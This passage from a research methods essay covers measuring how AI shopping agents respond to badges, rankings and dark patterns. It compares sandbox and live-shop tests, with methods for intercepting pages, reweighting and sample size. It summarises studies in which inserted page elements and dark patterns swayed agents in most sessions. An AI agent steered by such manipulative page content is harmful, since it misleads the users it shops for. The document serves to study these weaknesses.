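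### Changing a live page before the agent sees it

Researchers can't usually put a badge on a retailer's website, but they can add one after the page leaves the retailer's server. ABxLab, the software that Cherep and colleagues used for their experiments with two browser tabs, works in this way. The agent requests a page and the site returns it. ABxLab then edits the HTML, for example by inserting a line under a product's title, and passes the edited version to the agent. In their notation, an intervention *I* turns the original observation *o* into the altered one:

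$$\tilde{o} = I(o)$$

Cherep and colleagues' software edits the page the agent sees without changing the website itself, so other customers never see the edit. The same edit can run on a mock page and a live one, showing the agent an identical badge in both. Cherep and colleagues write on the project's website that the software can turn any existing website into a test environment, but their published study applied it only to the mock shop OneStopMarket.

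SusBench shows that altering pages with a browser extension works on live sites. Guo and colleagues wrote an extension that altered pages on 55 websites, including Amazon, Target and eBay, for 313 tasks. For each alteration, one function recognises the right page, another inserts the new element and a third records how the agent responds. The researchers also tested 29 people, 25 of whom believed the insertions came from the websites themselves. The five agents tested responded to the inserted element in 87% to 94% of sessions. SusBench has no sandbox arm, so it can't show whether the agents would have behaved differently in a mock shop.

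Interception can swap two listings that the page has already loaded, but moving a product up from the fifth page of results would take extra work. If it lowers a displayed price, the real price may reappear in the cart. It therefore suits changes to badges, product descriptions and the order of listings on a single page better than changes to prices or a shop's whole ranking.

### What SimGym offers as a model

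Li, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *SimGym*, checked simulated shoppers against A/B tests from 50 real shops on a large e-commerce platform. Each shop had shown human visitors either its usual design or a new one and measured the difference in the share who added something to the cart. The researchers left out shops where a promotion, a price change or a new range of products might have caused the difference.

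Li, Malik and colleagues then sent 600 agents per shop to browse the two versions, and ran each simulation twice. The agents used Gemini 3 Flash and had shopper profiles based on earlier visitors' clicks, with traits such as price sensitivity and how much they explored. The researchers scored direction by how often the agents' changes and the people's went the same way, and size by the correlation between the two sets of changes.

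| Version of the agents | Same direction as people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 77% | 0.55 |
| Without screenshots | 70% | 0.49 |
| With a product and buying advice, but no shopper profile | 44% | 0.02 |
| With only a product to look for | 51% | −0.14 |
| Without memory of the session | 42% | 0.00 |

With only 50 shops, the 95% confidence intervals for the full version are wide, at 66% to 87% for direction and 0.32 to 0.72 for the correlation. Still, the drop without profiles or memory is large. Many agents without memory got stuck in loops, but those without a profile had the same browser and model as the full version and still predicted nothing. Researchers could test a sandbox in the same way, removing the product pages or the filters to see which its accuracy depends on.

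A test of sandboxes should improve on this scoring in two ways. First, researchers should report the average error as well as the correlation, because a correlation does not show whether the sizes of the changes match. If the agents' changes were always exactly three times the people's, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Second, the benchmark for predicting the direction of a change should not always be 50%. If 70% of the new designs increased purchases, someone who predicted an increase every time would be right in 70% of shops.

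SimGym tests agents as stand-ins for human shoppers. Its agents browsed live storefronts, so it compares agents with people rather than a sandbox with a live shop. To adapt the method, researchers would measure effects on agents in a sandbox and check how well they predict the effects on the same agents in live shops. They would still need dozens of shops, because each shop provides only one pair of results.

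### Randomised rankings as a benchmark

When a shop shuffles its own listings for some visitors, researchers can measure the position effect on the live site without any interception. Expedia's randomly ordered lists provide such a benchmark for people. Researchers could rebuild those lists in a sandbox and first have people book hotels there. If clicks declined with rank about as much as they did on Expedia, the sandbox would preserve at least the human position effect. Agents could then use the same lists, and any difference between their choices and people's would be easier to attribute to the agents.

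To measure how agents behave on a live shop, a retailer would have to shuffle the results shown to a small share of visiting agents and record what they opened and bought. Such randomisation is practical when merchants cooperate. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a study of AI sales assistants, randomised human visitors on 100 websites over 153 days. A merchant could assign AI shopping agents to different rankings in much the same way.

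Access to the shop's records would also solve a problem with interception, because the retailer can change the order of its whole catalogue. But the retailer chooses what to test and may not publish an unfavourable result.

### Predicting a live effect by reweighting

A sandbox estimate can be right for the choice sets in the experiment and wrong for a shop with a different mix. If researchers know the mix, they can correct for it. They sort choice sets into types, estimate the effect for each type in the sandbox, and weight each estimate by how often the type occurs in the live shop:

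$$\text{live effect} = \sum_t w_t \, \tau_t$$

Here τ is the sandbox effect for choice sets of type *t*, and *w* is the share of live choice sets of that type. The shares add up to 1.

The types could be the three from ABxLab: ordinary pairs, pairs with the same rating, and pairs with the same rating and price. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the choices in a live shop. With GPT-5's nudge effects, the prediction is

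$$0.80 \times 13.4 + 0.15 \times 21.7 + 0.05 \times 53.3 \approx 16.6 \text{ pp}$$

In a shop that sells mostly near-identical phone cases, the shares might instead be 20%, 30% and 50%. The same three sandbox results would then predict an effect of about 36 percentage points. Both predictions require only a count of how often products tie, not a new experiment with agents.

The formula assumes that a nudge has the same effect in the sandbox as in the live shop whenever the type of choice set is the same. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, gives several conditions that this requires. The treatment has to be identical in both settings, so a plain line of text in the sandbox can't show the effect of a bright badge in the shop. The researchers must have measured everything that both changes the effect and differs between the settings.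 And every type of choice set found in the live shop has to occur in the sandbox. A results page with 24 staplers fails this last condition, because all three types in the example are pairs.

The data from DECEPTICON allow a rough check of the method. Cuvin and colleagues report how well six kinds of dark pattern worked on the generated sites. The mix of patterns was very different on the saved real pages. Designs that sneak in costs or products made up 15% of the generated tasks and 45% of the real ones. The middle column of the table applies the formula to their results, using the mix on the real pages.

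| Agent's model | Generated sites | Generated sites, reweighted | Saved real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 77.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 64.6% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 69.6% | 67.5% |
| o3 | 59.6% | 57.1% | 55.0% |

Reweighting reduces the average error from 4.7 to 3.2 pp. It brings the predictions for both Gemini models to within about 2 pp of their results on real pages, but makes the prediction for GPT-5 clearly worse. The mix of dark patterns therefore explains at most part of the gap. The individual designs also differed between the two sets, and the real pages had no control version without the dark pattern, so this test is weaker than the paired experiment would be.

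*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) reports that, in human studies, differences in measured characteristics could not account for the differences in results between sites. It proposes using the measured differences to estimate how large the unmeasured ones might be, and widening the prediction interval accordingly. Applying this method to shopping agents would require results from several live shops, to measure how far reweighted predictions usually are from the actual results.

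### How many sessions the test needs

Suppose a badge raises a product's chance of selection from 10% to 15%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such an effect (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect (5% significance). The standard formula for the number of sessions in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85\,]}{(0.15 - 0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

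The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. An experiment with one group that sees the badge and one that does not takes about 1,360 sessions in one shop.

Comparing the effects in two shops takes more sessions than testing for an effect in one, because both estimates contain random error. If the badge adds 5 percentage points in the sandbox and nothing in the live shop, researchers need about 1,250 sessions in each of the four groups to detect the difference, or 5,000 in total. If it adds 2.5 points in the live shop, they need about 5,200 per group. Testing the direction of the effect therefore takes far fewer sessions than testing its size precisely.

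*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough guide to the cost of live testing. It tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, including purchases and bookings. The average task cost $7.51 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.64 with GLM-5. At those rates, the 2,500 live sessions in the smaller comparison, which covers one model and one badge, would cost about $19,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $1,600 with GLM-5. Sessions that end at the cart might cost less.

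More sessions with the same stapler do not show how the badge works on other products. Buecheler and colleagues used six product pairs per condition and warn that confidence intervals based on so few pairs can be too narrow. It is better to spread the sessions over many products if the conclusion is about a whole shop, and over many shops if it is about online retail.

### Changing catalogues, new models and blocked agents

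A live shop can sell out of a product or start a sale during the experiment. If researchers ran all the sandbox sessions in May and all the live ones in June, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the shop or the month. They should run both kinds of session in random order within the same few hours, and save a new copy of the live page whenever it changes. Guo and colleagues kept their tasks usable for longer by choosing widely available products and writing dates as "next Sunday" instead of fixed days. Some sessions still failed, for example because a coffee shop was closed when the agent visited at night.

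Model updates cause a similar problem, as happened when Google changed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers may be able to request a dated version through a developer's interface, but a consumer product can change without notice. Mixing sandbox and live sessions protects the comparison between the shops, because an update then affects both. Repeating a small set of unchanged sandbox trials every day would show when the agent's behaviour shifted.

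Retailers' terms may forbid automated visits or limit what researchers can collect, so a research team would need to check each site's terms. Getting the retailer's permission would be safer than posing as an ordinary customer. Technical barriers further limit which sites researchers can test. Guo and colleagues dropped websites whose CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out bots) stopped the agents, and anti-bot systems frequently blocked the agents in ClawBench. Results from the remaining sites may not hold for retailers that block agents, though agents would seldom get to choose a product on those retailers' sites.

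Guo and colleagues excluded failed sessions in which the agent never responded to the inserted element. Doing this in a paired test could distort the result, for example if the badge confused some agents so much that they gave up. Counting every session in its assigned group, with "bought nothing" as a possible outcome, avoids this problem. Researchers should also record separately when a site blocked the agent.

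### Stopping before payment

Thousands of real orders would be expensive, and returning the goods would burden the retailer. The simplest solution is to end each session when the agent adds a product to the cart, as ABxLab does. But the agent might still drop the product at checkout, for instance when the delivery cost appears.

Zhang and colleagues let the agent go further, up to the final request that would place the order. For each task, a person first completes the process and identifies that request. When an agent later triggers it, the software records its contents and blocks it before it reaches the website. All earlier steps, including searches, forms and page loads, happen on the live site. In a check with human users, the software blocked the final request in all 153 tasks and did not block any ordinary navigation.

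The recorded request shows which product, quantity and extras the agent tried to order. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks with real payments that they could not safely intercept, and tasks where an earlier step already had consequences. Some shops, for example, may reserve stock as soon as a product enters the cart, so researchers would have to check this for each site.

Agents' visits can affect a live shop's data even if they never place an order. Li, Malik and colleagues recommend keeping simulated sessions clearly separate from real traffic so that they don't distort a merchant's statistics or the data that train its recommendation system. The visits can also change the conditions of the experiment. If a shop ranks products partly by how often visitors add them to the cart, thousands of agents choosing the same stapler could push it up the page, and later sessions would no longer start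 from the same list.
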